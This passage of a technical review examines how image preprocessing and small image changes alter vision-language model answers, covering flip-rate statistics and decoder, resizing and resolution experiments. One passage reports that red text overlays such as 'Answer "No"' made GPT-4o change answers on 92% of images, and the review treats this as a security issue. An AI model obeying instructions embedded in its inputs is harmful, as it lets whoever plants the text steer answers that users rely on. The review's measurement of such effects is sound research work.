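Kübler and colleagues object that there is no principled null hypothesis about flips, since harmless changes also cause them. When they moved their model to different serving software or hardware, 2.4% to 2.8% of scores flipped, about twice the rate of a plain rerun. This is a good argument against a universal limit such as 5%, but a weaker one against a comparison with the tester's own rerun on the same servers. If the new library had no effect, the rerun and the new-library run would be interchangeable, so an item that differed from the first run in only one of them would be equally likely to differ in either. McNemar's test therefore applies again. With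 30 changes in the rerun and 90 under the new library, the statistic lies between 30 and 60, depending on how many items changed in both, so noise is not a plausible explanation for the whole 9%.

The noise floor doesn't change the earlier conclusion about accuracy, because the 75 flips counted in McNemar's test already include the random ones, which are equally likely in either direction.

Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation in a model's answers to the same question from the variation due to the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only the first kind, but Wang found that this kind was usually larger when comparing two text models on the same questions. On a 164-question coding test, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points.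 Pairing the two models' results on each question reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

### Measures for several transformations

Testers usually try more than one transformation. Write aᵢ for the answer to item i with the original image and aᵢₖ for the answer after transformation k, with N items and K transformations. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Then:

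Answer-change rate = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σₖ 1[aᵢₖ ≠ aᵢ]

Any-change rate = (1/N) Σᵢ maxₖ 1[aᵢₖ ≠ aᵢ]

The any-change rate is the share of items with at least one changed answer. It can be much higher than the answer-change rate when many transformations are tested. For one Qwen2.5-VL model, Rosenfeld and colleagues report that both rates were 8% with a single scaling transformation. With all 27 transformations, the answer-change rate was 7% and the any-change rate was 36%.

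The any-change rate can only rise as a tester adds transformations, so it means little unless the number of transformations is also reported. It also needs its own noise floor, measured over as many identical reruns as there are transformations. The answer-change rate doesn't automatically rise with the number of transformations, but it doesn't show how the changes are distributed across items. If every answer had an independent 7% chance of changing, about 86% of items would have changed at least once across 27 transformations (1 − 0.93²⁷). The actual figure was 36%, which shows that the changes were concentrated on a minority of fragile items.

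Rosenfeld and colleagues also calculate an entropy for each item, which measures how mixed its answers are:

Hᵢ = −Σₐ pₐ ln pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of the item's answers equal to a, including the answer to the original image. If all 28 answers agree, the entropy is 0. If 21 are "yes" and 7 are "no", it is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.56.

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer came from the original image. Suppose the model answers "yes" to the original and "no" to all 27 transformed copies. The entropy is only 0.15, the same as if it had answered "yes" to 26 of the copies and "no" to one. The answer-change rate would be 100% in the first case and 4% in the second. Entropy is therefore useful for finding items where the model gives inconsistent answers, but it can make a consistent shift look almost harmless.

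Other measures suit a transformation that comes in steps, such as resizing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, test each image at 12 resolutions, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer side. They use Spearman's correlation to check whether accuracy rises with resolution:

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/(n(n² − 1))

To calculate it, the tester ranks the n resolutions by size and again by accuracy, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of resolution i. A value of 1 means accuracy rises with each increase in resolution, and −1 means it falls each time. The formula uses only ranks, so the value doesn't reflect how much accuracy changes. A model whose accuracy climbs from 50.0% to 51.1% in steps of 0.1 points scores 1, and so does one that climbs from 20% to 80%.

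To measure the size of the fluctuations, Li and colleagues add up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring resolutions, ignoring whether they are gains or losses. They call the result the absolute continuous error (ACE). Dividing it by the average accuracy gives the relative continuous error (RCE):

ACE = Σᵢ |Accᵢ₊₁ − Accᵢ|, summed from i = 1 to n − 1

RCE = ACE/Accₐᵥg

Both formulas count steady improvement as fluctuation. MiniCPM-o-2.6's accuracy rose from 36.3% to 58.5% as resolution increased, without ever falling, yet its ACE is 0.222, the same as its total gain. Qwen2.5-VL has the worst ACE in the study, at 0.299, but 0.237 of that is the net gain between the smallest and largest images. Subtracting the net change from ACE leaves only the back-and-forth movement, which is 0.062 for Qwen2.5-VL and zero for MiniCPM-o-2.6. This remainder is closer to what most people mean by instability.

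Random variation also inflates ACE, because chance rises and falls add together instead of cancelling. *Res-Bench* has 1,200 questions at each resolution. If a model's true accuracy were constant and 10% of its scores flipped at random between neighbouring resolutions, its ACE would still average about 0.08.

RCE is intended to make strong and weak models comparable, but it gives the weaker model a worse score when both fluctuate equally. With Spearman's correlation, ACE and RCE, as with the accuracy difference, gains on some items can hide losses on others.

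### Intervals and false alarms

The paired bootstrap works for all of these measures, including those with no simple formula for the standard error. The tester draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps its answers from both pipelines. The tester calculates the measure on this new set, repeats the procedure several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. Feng and colleagues use this method to compare one model's accuracy on the same questions with different visual markers, and treat the difference as significant if the range excludes zero.

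All the answers about one image have to stay together in the draw. A thousand receipts with 27 transformations each give 27,000 comparisons, but a faint receipt is likely to cause problems in many of its 27 versions, so the comparisons are not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard-error formulas for such grouped data. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these comparisons, notes that the correct standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones.

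Testing many transformations separately also produces false alarms. With 27 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each transformation would need a p-value below 0.05/27 = 0.0019. This correction limits false alarms but can miss real effects, especially when the tests are correlated.

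*Maya a1* (2026), a study of whether the order of options affects a decision model, does not correct for multiple comparisons. Instead, it requires a p-value below 0.01 and an effect of at least 5 points, both fixed in advance. These thresholds exclude trivial differences, but they would also exclude a 4-point loss on receipts.

Kübler and colleagues offer alternatives for a model tested on several benchmarks. One adds up the flips across all the benchmarks, which works best when a small loss affects many of them. Another takes the largest loss relative to its standard error, which works best when only one benchmark is affected. Both can be adapted to transformations, but the transformed copies come from the same images, so their results aren't independent. One solution is to shuffle which of each item's 28 answers counts as the original, and recalculate the largest loss after each shuffle.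 If the real largest loss exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, it is significant even after allowing for the 27 comparisons.

To shorten the test, Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran one model ten times with mild randomness and removed the questions whose score never changed, which almost halved a 12,000-question test. The smaller test kept 86% of the flips that one compressed model had caused in the full set. It is good for detecting a loss, but its flip rate is no longer a good estimate of what users will experience. For that compressed model, the rate rose from 21% to 31% only because the questions that were always answered correctly or always answered wrongly had been removed.

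If no answers change, the bootstrap gives an interval from 0 to 0, because resampling unchanged items can't produce a changed one. A better upper limit is the highest true rate of change that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing no changes. If a share p of all items would change, the chance of seeing no changes in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives p = 0.0099, or about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.

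A service that reads 100,000 receipts a day could pass such a test and still have up to about 1,000 changed answers daily. The trials must also be independent. Thirty receipts with ten transformations each make 300 comparisons, but they only show that fewer than about 10% of receipts would change under any of the ten.

### Deciding whether two answers are the same

All these measures work only if the tester can tell whether an answer has changed. This is easy for answers like "yes" or "B", once software has removed differences in capitals, spaces and full stops, as Rosenfeld and colleagues do. Numbers need more care, because a rule that deletes all punctuation turns both "18.60" and "1,860" into "1860" and would hide a serious misreading.

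Exact matching exaggerates changes in longer answers. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of identical runs at temperature zero, although the texts were mostly very similar. Measuring how many words two answers share doesn't solve the problem, because it can rate a misreading as closer to the original answer than a correct paraphrase is. If the original answer is "The total is 18.60", the misreading "The total is 16.60" shares three of five distinct words with it, while the correct paraphrase "The receipt shows a total of 18.60" shares only three of eight.

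If only one fact in the answer matters, the tester can ask the model to put it on the final line, then compare only that line. Kaplan does this for mathematical problems, allowing a small numerical tolerance. Otherwise, a person or another AI model has to judge the text. In Kaplan's study of compressed models, an AI judge rates each response on a seven-point scale without knowing which system wrote it. To check the judge, Kaplan has it rate two runs of the unmodified model, where the average difference in ratings should be zero. Over 220 prompts, the average difference was −0.05, with an interval that included zero.

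A steady bias in the judge cancels out in such a comparison if it affects both sets of answers equally. But ratings measure quality, and two different wrong totals can receive the same low score. To find changed answers, the judge has to compare the two texts directly and check whether they give the same facts. The tester should include pairs from identical reruns to measure how often the judge reports a change that is only noise. Giving the judge a verified transcript of the receipt instead of the photograph also helps, because the judge then can't misread the image in the same way as the model under test.

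Testers need to convert coordinates to the original image's scale before comparing them. If a model points to x = 476 in a receipt that preprocessing shrank from 3,024 to 952 pixels wide, the position in the original is 476 × 3,024/952 = 1,512. Any cropping or padding on the left also shifts the position and has to be undone. For a click, the natural test is whether it lands on the right button. For boxes, testers commonly divide the area where two boxes overlap by the total area they cover together. Two boxes 100 pixels square, offset horizontally by 10 pixels, score 0.82, but boxes 20 pixels square with the same offset score only 0.33. A single pass mark would therefore be much stricter for small objects than for large ones, so the distance in pixels is worth reporting too.

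Testers should count refusals separately from right and wrong answers. Suppose a model reads 800 receipts correctly and 200 incorrectly, and after a preprocessing change it reads 760 correctly and 140 incorrectly and declines to answer on 100. If the tester leaves out the refusals, accuracy appears to rise from 80% to 84%, although the model now reads 40 fewer receipts correctly. Whether the change is for the worse depends on how many of the refused receipts were legible. Technical failures, such as a server rejecting a large file, belong in another category because they don't reflect how the model interprets images.

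### Choosing transformations that keep the answer fixed

A changed answer counts against a system only if the correct answer stayed the same, which depends on the question as well as the image. Making an image of a receipt slightly smaller changes the correct answer to "How many pixels wide is this picture?" but not to "What is the total?" Cropping 16 pixels from each edge is harmless for most photographs, as Rosenfeld and colleagues say of their own test images, but it could remove the last digit of a total printed near a receipt's margin.

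The best check is to show the transformed images, at the resolution the model receives, to people who haven't seen the originals and ask them the same questions. Items they can't answer belong in a separate group, where the test measures lost information and whether the model responds that the image is unreadable. Transformations that add content also need separate treatment. Rosenfeld and colleagues include one that writes red text such as 'Answer "No"' across the picture. GPT-4o's answer changed for 92% of images under that transformation alone, which accounts for almost all of the 93% any-change rate they report for the model.

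Rotation is harder to classify. Rosenfeld and colleagues count 30° rotations in either direction as mild transformations, and enlarge the canvas to avoid cropping the image. But they acknowledge that the answers to some questions in their main test set, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, can depend on the image's orientation. They therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to separate questions that depend on orientation from those that don't, and rotated the images through the full circle in steps of 30°. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, as expected, but many answers in the other group changed too.

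This supports their view that models are sensitive to rotation itself, but the sorting isn't foolproof. The instructions to Claude concerned the wording of the questions, which isn't always enough to tell whether the answer depends on orientation. For example, the answer to "What number is on the ball?" can change if the picture is upside down, because a 6 then looks like a 9. Resampling and blank corners from the 30° turn may also have changed some answers. Quarter turns avoid both problems because they only rearrange the existing pixels.

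Deciding whether to test the model or the whole system largely settles the dispute. In a test of the model, the rotated picture is the input, so the tester has to remove questions that depend on orientation. In a test of the system, the tester imitates a lost orientation flag by turning the picture 90° after the user has uploaded it. If the user asks which way an arrow points, the right answer is still its direction in the upright photograph they saw, so the tester can keep questions that depend on orientation.

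## Experiments with mismatched decoding, resizing and colour software

Researchers test preprocessing software directly by keeping the image files and the model fixed and changing only the program that turns the files into numbers. They first did this with image classifiers, which pick one label for a photograph from a fixed list. The main experiments, published between 2018 and 2023, used the ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 possible labels. Researchers measured top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's first choice is correct. ImageNet's validation set contains 50,000 photographs, so a loss of one percentage point means 500 fewer correct labels.

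This work is now mostly of historical interest because its classifiers are much smaller than today's VLMs and can't do tasks such as reading a receipt. But it shows which mismatches can hurt performance and how easily researchers can attribute the effect to the wrong step.

### Colour order and cropping

Dakkak, Xiong and colleagues (2018), in *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?*, reran six published classifiers on their platform, MLModelScope. With what they took to be the correct preprocessing, five of the six matched the developers' published accuracy to within 0.04 points, and Inception-v3 came within 0.4. This put their baseline close to the reference pipeline, and they then changed one step at a time.

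Swapping red and blue lowered accuracy by 11 to 14 points. One version of ResNet-50 fell from 77.4% to 63.2% but still labelled most photographs correctly, presumably because shape is enough to identify many objects, such as dogs. A programmer who tried the system on a few pictures could easily miss the fault. Models also differ in whether they take colour values pixel by pixel or one whole colour at a time. Using the wrong order reduced accuracy so much that the researchers left the results out of their table, but a programmer would notice such a large drop.

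The effect of leaving out the centre crop is less clear. The paper's text reports a loss of 1.45 to 7.5 points, and Dakkak and colleagues repeat that range in the 2020 paper on the platform. The table in both papers shows losses of only 0.14 to 2.01 points, with four of the six models close to 1.5. Neither paper explains the discrepancy. The table is the safer source because it lists each model's score.

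### Decoders

The MLModelScope papers compare decoders only on example images. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (Li, Dakkak and colleagues, 2019) traces part of the difference between decoders to the constants that convert a JPEG's brightness and colour values back to red, green and blue. To get red, Pillow multiplies one of the colour values by 1.402 and OpenCV by 1.403. That colour value is never more than 128 from zero, so the results differ by at most 0.13 of a brightness level, which rounding can turn into a difference of one level out of 255.

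Wang and colleagues measured how such differences affect accuracy. They built the ImageNet-S dataset by running the ImageNet files through different decoders and resize methods, then saving the results as raw pixel values so that a second JPEG compression would not alter them. They then tested 13 classifiers. For each classifier, accuracy with Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg differed by at most 0.04 percentage points, or 20 of 50,000 photographs.

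A fourth program, NVIDIA's DALI, raised every model's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. This is unexpected because, according to the paper, the models were trained on images prepared with Pillow. The later benchmark *SysNoise*, which shares several authors with ImageNet-S, suggests an explanation. *SysNoise* trained its classifiers with DALI, and its starting accuracies for four MobileNetV2 models match the DALI scores in ImageNet-S to two decimal places. DALI was therefore probably the reference pipeline for at least those four models, and the apparent gain reflects the accuracy they lost when other software replaced it.

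Across the 26 classifiers in *SysNoise*, changing the decoder lowered scores by between 0.1 and 2.0 points, with a median of about 0.8. But the researchers had used DALI for both decoding and resizing during training. If the tests replaced both, resizing caused some of the loss. The paper's object-detection models, which were trained with Pillow, lost at most 0.04 points when the decoder changed. This also suggests that resizing contributed to the classifiers' loss, but detection is a different task, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

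In a separate experiment in ImageNet-S, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points of accuracy when the test images were decoded with FFmpeg, although FFmpeg had made almost no difference to the other 13 models. The paper does not explain this difference. On this evidence, changing the decoder often has almost no effect on accuracy, but a tester can't assume so for a new combination of model and software.

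Programmers usually change decoders for speed. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) found that, for large camera files, the choice changed average speed by at most 9% relative to Pillow. The choice can affect speed more for smaller or mixed files. The benchmark also excluded 276 WhatsApp images because some decoders rejected them. Switching decoders can therefore cause some files to fail, and an accuracy comparison that uses only files every decoder can open will miss these failures.

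### Resizing

Resizing had a larger effect than the choice between Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. Wang and colleagues tried nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic resizing from both Pillow and OpenCV. For each of the 13 classifiers, the best and worst methods were between 1.2 and 2.0 points apart, and both versions of nearest neighbour always came last. (The averages printed in the paper are wrong, because they divide the sum of six scores by seven.)

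How much a model's score drops depends heavily on the images it was trained on. The researchers trained several copies of ResNet-50, each with a different resize method. The copy trained with Pillow's bilinear method scored 76.6% on images resized the same way, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear method and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. The two bilinear scores probably differ because Pillow smooths an image as it shrinks it, while OpenCV's default doesn't.

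The reverse change did less harm. A copy trained on Pillow's nearest-neighbour images scored 76.0% on those and at least 74.9% with every other method. Training on rough images seems to prepare a model for smooth ones better than the reverse, though this result comes from only one architecture.

*SysNoise* extended the test to more resize methods and to vision transformers. It also imitated hardware that handles images as brightness and colour values, by converting the pixels to that form and back. The losses in percentage points were:

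| Step changed | 20 convolutional networks | 6 vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder, average | 0.29 to 1.98 | 0.11 to 1.04 |
| Resizing, average over methods | 0.45 to 4.02 | 0.21 to 0.99 |
| Resizing, worst method | 0.93 to 9.31 | 0.74 to 1.79 |
| Colour conversion | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.46 to 1.21 |

The median model lost about one point on average from resizing. The 9.31-point loss comes from MCUNet, a network small enough to run on a microcontroller. Within a model family, larger models generally lost less. A ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width lost 2.1 points on average, compared with 0.6 for ResNet-101.

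Colour conversion reverses the usual pattern, because every transformer lost more accuracy than any convolutional network. The paper's table has no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation suggests that if 3% of predictions flipped between right and wrong, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.15 percentage points on 50,000 photographs. Many of the convolutional networks' losses are near that level, while the transformers' losses are well above it. VLMs usually contain transformers, so this result is a good reason to test colour conversion on them.

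Software can also change the result by resizing twice. An upload form might halve a picture and the provider might halve it again, while the reference pipeline shrinks it to a quarter in one step. *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (Shocher, 2026) shows that the two methods generally give different images, even with the usual smoothing.

Shrinking an image in two steps instead of one can make a thin line paler, even with the same library and the same resizing rule. Suppose a white image contains one black column, next to the centre of a new pixel. With smoothed bilinear resizing, a single fourfold reduction gives that column a weight of 7/32, so the new pixel's value is 255 × 25/32, or about 199. Two halvings give the column a weight of 6/32, which raises the value to about 207.

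### Losses in other tasks

*SysNoise* also tested object detection, where a model finds objects and draws boxes around them. Changing the resize method lowered the score of Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, built here on ResNet-50, by an average of 1.1 points out of 100 and by 3.2 at worst. Combining all the mismatches lowered it by 10.7 points.

That total also includes losses from changes outside preprocessing, to the arithmetic inside the network and to the calculation of the boxes afterwards. When the researchers made those changes one at a time, the losses added up to 7.3 points, compared with 1.2 for average changes in decoding, resizing and colour conversion. In segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a street scene, no change in preprocessing lowered the score by more than 0.06 points, whereas some changes inside the network lowered it by more than 4.

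How much resizing reduces performance depends on the task, the model and the pipeline used in training, so a single figure would be misleading even for models from the same few years.

### Training on a mixture

Wang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on images resized with a random mixture of all six methods. It scored between 75.8% and 76.4% depending on the resize method used in testing, while a copy trained only on images resized with Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.1% and 76.6%. Training on the mixture lowered accuracy by 0.4 points under Pillow's bilinear method but raised the worst score by almost four points. Training on a similar mixture of decoders kept accuracy within about 0.1 points across Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg. *SysNoise* reports the same figures, so the two papers should be counted as one experiment.

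The test used only the six methods in the training mixture, so it doesn't show whether the model would work reliably with a method it wasn't trained on. Mixed training is also an option only for people who train the model. A company that downloads a finished VLM will find it much easier to copy the reference pipeline.

Other remedies did worse. Adversarial training trains a model on images altered to fool it. In ImageNet-S, the strongest version narrowed the gap between the best and worst resize methods from 5 points to 1, but accuracy under Pillow's bilinear method fell from 75.6% to 53.1%. *SysNoise* reports that adversarial training increased the losses from decoding and resizing in some cases. The paper also tests a method that adjusts the model while it is running. With this method, ResNet-50's average loss from resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.67 points.

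### Vision-language models

Recent studies of VLMs are similar to these experiments but do not repeat them. *Can't Find Waldo* (2026) tests ten VLMs, but it varies padding and resolution instead of the software that reads the file. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) study the resizing software used with VLMs, but they keep the software fixed and look for two images that it makes identical.

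If software halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring columns, columns with values 100 and 200 become 150, and so do columns with values 200 and 100. The question "Is the left column darker?" has opposite answers for the two originals, but the model receives 150 in both cases. Real resize methods use more columns and overlapping weights, which makes it harder to find different originals that produce the same result. The researchers wrote a program, AliasForge, that searches for them using the resizing software's exact whole-number arithmetic.

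The search succeeded for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations. For the other three, the method provably cannot produce a pair. VLMs gave both images exactly the same score in all 18 pairs tested, but in none of the 18 control pairs. No prompt or extra reasoning could have helped the models tell the images apart, because preprocessing had removed the difference before the models ran.

This proves that resizing can remove the evidence a VLM needs, but the researchers built the images to show this, and they caution that such pairs alone aren't enough to diagnose errors on natural images. The collisions also depend on exact arithmetic. None of the 72 patterns that only approximately cancelled out produced a collision, and about 1% of the output values still differed. Switching libraries could therefore restore a difference that the old library removed, or remove one that it kept.

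These experiments do not show how often a VLM's answers would change if someone switched from Pillow to OpenCV or torchvision, turned smoothing off, or ignored a colour profile. The classifier figures can't be used to estimate this either. VLMs might be more robust than classifiers because their encoders are larger and have seen more varied images. They might also be more fragile, because the answer to a question about a receipt can depend on a decimal point a few pixels wide, whereas a dog that a classifier has to recognise usually fills much of the photograph.

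### Cause and frequency

These experiments can establish cause. If the file, the model and everything else stay the same, a repeatable difference must come from the step that changed. The DALI results show how this reasoning can fail when a replacement may affect two steps. *SysNoise* used fixed library versions to control for other possible causes, and accuracy varied by less than 0.0001% across repeated tests on ResNet-18.

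Some VLMs allow an equally clean comparison. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), three open models gave the same results on every repeated run at temperature zero, but GPT-4o's accuracy on 625 images varied by about 0.2 points over 31 runs. A tester using a model like GPT-4o would have to separate the effect of new software from this run-to-run variation.

The classifier tables report accuracy but not the answer-change rate. For one ResNet-50, switching from Pillow to OpenCV for decoding changed the number of correct predictions by only 9 out of 50,000, but many more predictions may have changed.

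Testing on photographs also limits the results. ImageNet pictures have 8 bits per colour, or 256 levels, while a medical scan may have 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. Software has to reduce those levels to 256 before a typical VLM can use the scan. Dividing by 16 and rounding down gives two tissues with values of 1,058 and 1,070 the same shade, 66. If the software instead spreads only the range from 900 to 1,300 over the 256 levels, the tissues become 101 and 108, but everything brighter than 1,300 turns white. The choice of this range, called a window, determines which details reach the model, and experiments on ordinary photographs can't measure its effect.

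These experiments also cannot show how common each mismatch is. *SysNoise* rates the frequency of decoder and resize mismatches as "very high" in a table, but gives no count of deployed systems to support the rating. A mild but common mismatch can cause a larger average loss than a severe but rare one. For example, if one system in a hundred swapped red and blue and lost 14 points, the average loss across all systems would be 0.14 points. If half of them used the wrong resize method and lost one point each, it would be 0.5 points.

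## Experiments with small shifts, padding and resolution

Other experiments keep the preprocessing software fixed and change the picture by moving it a few pixels, adding a border or shrinking it. Most test VLMs instead of classifiers, so they are closer to the receipt problem.

Some of these changes remove detail needed to answer the question, while others, such as a four-pixel shift, keep all the text in the image. The results therefore combine the effects of lost detail and model instability.

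### Small shifts and borders

Rosenfeld and colleagues took questions from four public datasets. They used 7,600 from NaturalBench, which pairs photographs so that the same question has a different correct answer for each. They also used 5,000 questions about words in photographs from TextVQA, 5,000 about documents from DocVQA, and about 14,000 from SeedBench, which covers skills such as counting and spatial relations.

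They made 27 altered copies of each image:

- eight circular sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels
- eight black borders or crops of 4 to 16 pixels
- one reduction to 90% of the original size
- two such reductions with a black or white border that restores the original size
- two rotations of 30°
- six overlays of red text

The table gives the any-change rate on NaturalBench, in percent, for each kind of change. Results for the two hosted models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, cover only the first 560 images.

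| | Shift | Border or crop | Reduction | Reduction with border | Rotation | Text | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 25 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24 | 21 | 9 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 52 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 14 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 21 | 12 | 32 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 14 | 13 | 2 | 8 | 27 | 13 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 9 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 18 | 8 | 11 | 15 | 92 | 93 |
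| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17 | 17 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 41 | 49 |

As calculated earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's changed answers cluster on a minority of fragile items. Overall, 7% of answers changed, and an affected item changed under about five of its 27 copies on average (0.07 × 27/0.36). Shifts alone show the same pattern. They changed 6% of answers, which would have affected 39% of items if the changes were independent (1 − 0.94⁸), but they affected only 17%. Most photographs therefore got the same answer under every shift tested.

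Shifts affected some types of questions more than others. On SeedBench, they changed the answer at least once for 31% of counting questions and 31% of questions about text, compared with 14% of questions about the overall scene. Reading a receipt is more like the first two types. In the other three collections, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer changed at least once for 34% to 38% of questions.

GPT-4o's 93% is a poor measure of its sensitivity to preprocessing, because it comes almost entirely from the text overlays, and no ordinary preprocessing step writes instructions across a picture. The models seem to have obeyed the text, which is a security problem. In the paper's breakdown, the overlay 'Answer "No"' lowered accuracy from 73% to 52% on questions whose right answer was yes, and raised it from 81% to 92% where the right answer was no. On the 21 copies without overlays, GPT-4o changed about 8%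 of its answers ((0.14 × 27 − 0.34 × 6)/21). Shifts changed its answer at least once on 19% of items.

Even the 19% is hard to interpret, because Rosenfeld and colleagues report no reruns on identical inputs. If each rerun changed a random 3% of answers (a 3% noise floor), 22% of items would change at least once over eight reruns (1 − 0.97⁸). In practice, noise clusters on fragile items, which lowers that figure, and GPT-4o's average answer-change rate under shifts, 8%, is higher than most published noise floors. Shifts therefore probably do affect GPT-4o, but the experiment can't show by how much. This is less of a concern for the open models, which the researchers could run themselves with random sampling turned off.

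The hosted models are also old. The GPT-4o version dates from May 2024, and both companies have since replaced these models several times. A newer generation of open models has not clearly solved the problem. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-2B changed its answer at least once on 37.6% of SeedBench images, compared with 34% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the earlier study. Both papers include rotations and text overlays, but their full sets of image changes differ and the newer model is much smaller, so the figures don't show a trend.

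Rosenfeld and colleagues tested only shifts in multiples of four pixels, up to 16. None of these is a multiple of 14, a common patch width, so the experiment can't show whether a shift by exactly one patch is safer than the others, as the theory of patch grids would suggest.

### Crossing a token boundary

Reducing images to 90% of their original size changed 2% of answers for LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3.5 and Phi-3.5, but 8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, which largely undoes an earlier reduction. When the researchers added a border to keep the original image size, objects did become smaller in the model's input, and the share of answers that changed for LLaVA-1.5 rose from 2% to 5%.

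Qwen2.5-VL accepts images of different sizes, so a smaller image can also have fewer visual tokens. This may have contributed to its 8% answer-change rate, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the rate was also 8% when a border kept the size constant.

*Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) isolates the effect of the token grid by comparing small resizes that change the number of tokens or the division into tiles with nearby resizes that change neither. Across models and tasks, the resizes that changed the token count or tiling switched answers between right and wrong more often. Both kinds of resize remove similar amounts of detail, so lost detail is unlikely to explain the difference. The result is direct evidence that adding a column of tokens can affect the answer.

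The paper also intervenes on the attention of one model, LLaVA-NeXT. Attention is the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the input influences the next token. When the arrangement of tokens led to an error, the model relied less on the part of the image that contained the requested field. For a receipt, this would mean that the total reached the model but had too little influence on the answer. The paper proposes "guided answering", which gives the model its own transcription of the text and cues about the field before it answers the original question.

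### Instability as a warning sign

An operator usually doesn't know the right answer to a customer's question, but can check whether the model's answer stays the same after a few small changes to the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that answers that stay the same are more likely to be right. On NaturalBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of all items and on 88% of those whose answer never changed across the altered copies of the image. Accuracy was 91% on items whose answer also stayed the same when the question was rephrased and when it was translated into 11 languages, but only 43% of items passed all three tests.

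The model's accuracy on unstable items, where small changes could alter the answer, can be calculated from these figures, but the paper gives two values for the share of stable items. One table lists 71%, while the any-change rate of 36% implies 64%. These values imply that the model answered between 56% and 62% of unstable items correctly. NaturalBench questions offer two options, so the model did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

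Stable answers can still be wrong, since a model that misreads a faded 8 as a 3 may do so every time. If 64% to 71% of items are stable and 12% of those are wrong, stable errors make up between 36% and 40% of the model's errors. An operator who sent every unstable answer to a person would review about a third of the answers and still miss more than a third of the mistakes. The check also takes a lot of compute, since the full version needs 27 extra runs for each question.

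Part of this signal overlaps with the model's confidence, which correlates strongly with stability. To see how much, Rosenfeld and colleagues measured the mutual information between stability under image changes and stability under wording changes, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other. About 28% of it remained after they accounted for confidence, so some questions seem to be fragile to both kinds of change for reasons the confidence score doesn't capture.

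The researchers then tried to predict a hosted model's mistakes from the behaviour of smaller, open models. They recorded which items stayed stable for the open models, trained a linear classifier on three-quarters of the data and used it to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would answer the remaining items correctly. Gemini's overall accuracy was 82%. At a setting where 92% of the answers predicted to be correct were correct, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers. Using Gemini's own confidence score instead identified only 21% at the same precision.

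This approach is useful in principle because some providers don't expose confidence scores, and anyone can run a small model on many altered copies with little compute. But the evidence is limited. If the researchers used the same 560 images as in their other tests of Gemini, they tested the classifier on about 140 images, and it approved the answers for about 50. Gemini's confidence score reached 87% precision when it approved the same share of right answers, so the classifier's advantage would be only two or three answers.

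The method also predicts whether Gemini's answer to the original image is right, which is different from whether that answer would stay the same if the preprocessing changed. Open models agree only weakly about which items are stable. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.11 to 0.35, and the highest was between two sizes of the same Qwen model. A small model's stability can help identify hard questions, but it is a poor substitute for testing the deployed model.

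### Losing detail at low resolution

*Res-Bench*, by Li and colleagues, is the largest of the resolution tests here, with 14,400 samples made from 1,200 questions at 12 image sizes each. The questions cover six abilities, with 200 for each: broad perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about objects, logical reasoning, mathematics and reading text. The researchers used only images whose width and height both exceed 1,344 pixels, the largest test size, and dropped any question that GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-72B could both answer without the picture.

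The tests covered eight models, all now old: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and six open models. Every model did better on the largest images than on the smallest, but the gain varied greatly by task. According to the trend lines in the paper, going from the smallest to the largest size added about 2 points of accuracy for broad perception and 46 for reading text. Between 112 and 1,344 pixels, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83% to 80% at recognising the type of scene, but rose from 2% to 71% at extracting particular fields from documents.

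Much of that difference is unavoidable. Shrinking a page from 1,344 pixels to 112 turns a letter 24 pixels tall into one 2 pixels tall, too small for anyone to read. Li and colleagues nevertheless include this unavoidable loss in their fluctuation scores when they conclude that models lack "resolution robustness" and rank Qwen2.5-VL as the least stable.

The table separates the net gain from the back-and-forth movement for all eight models:

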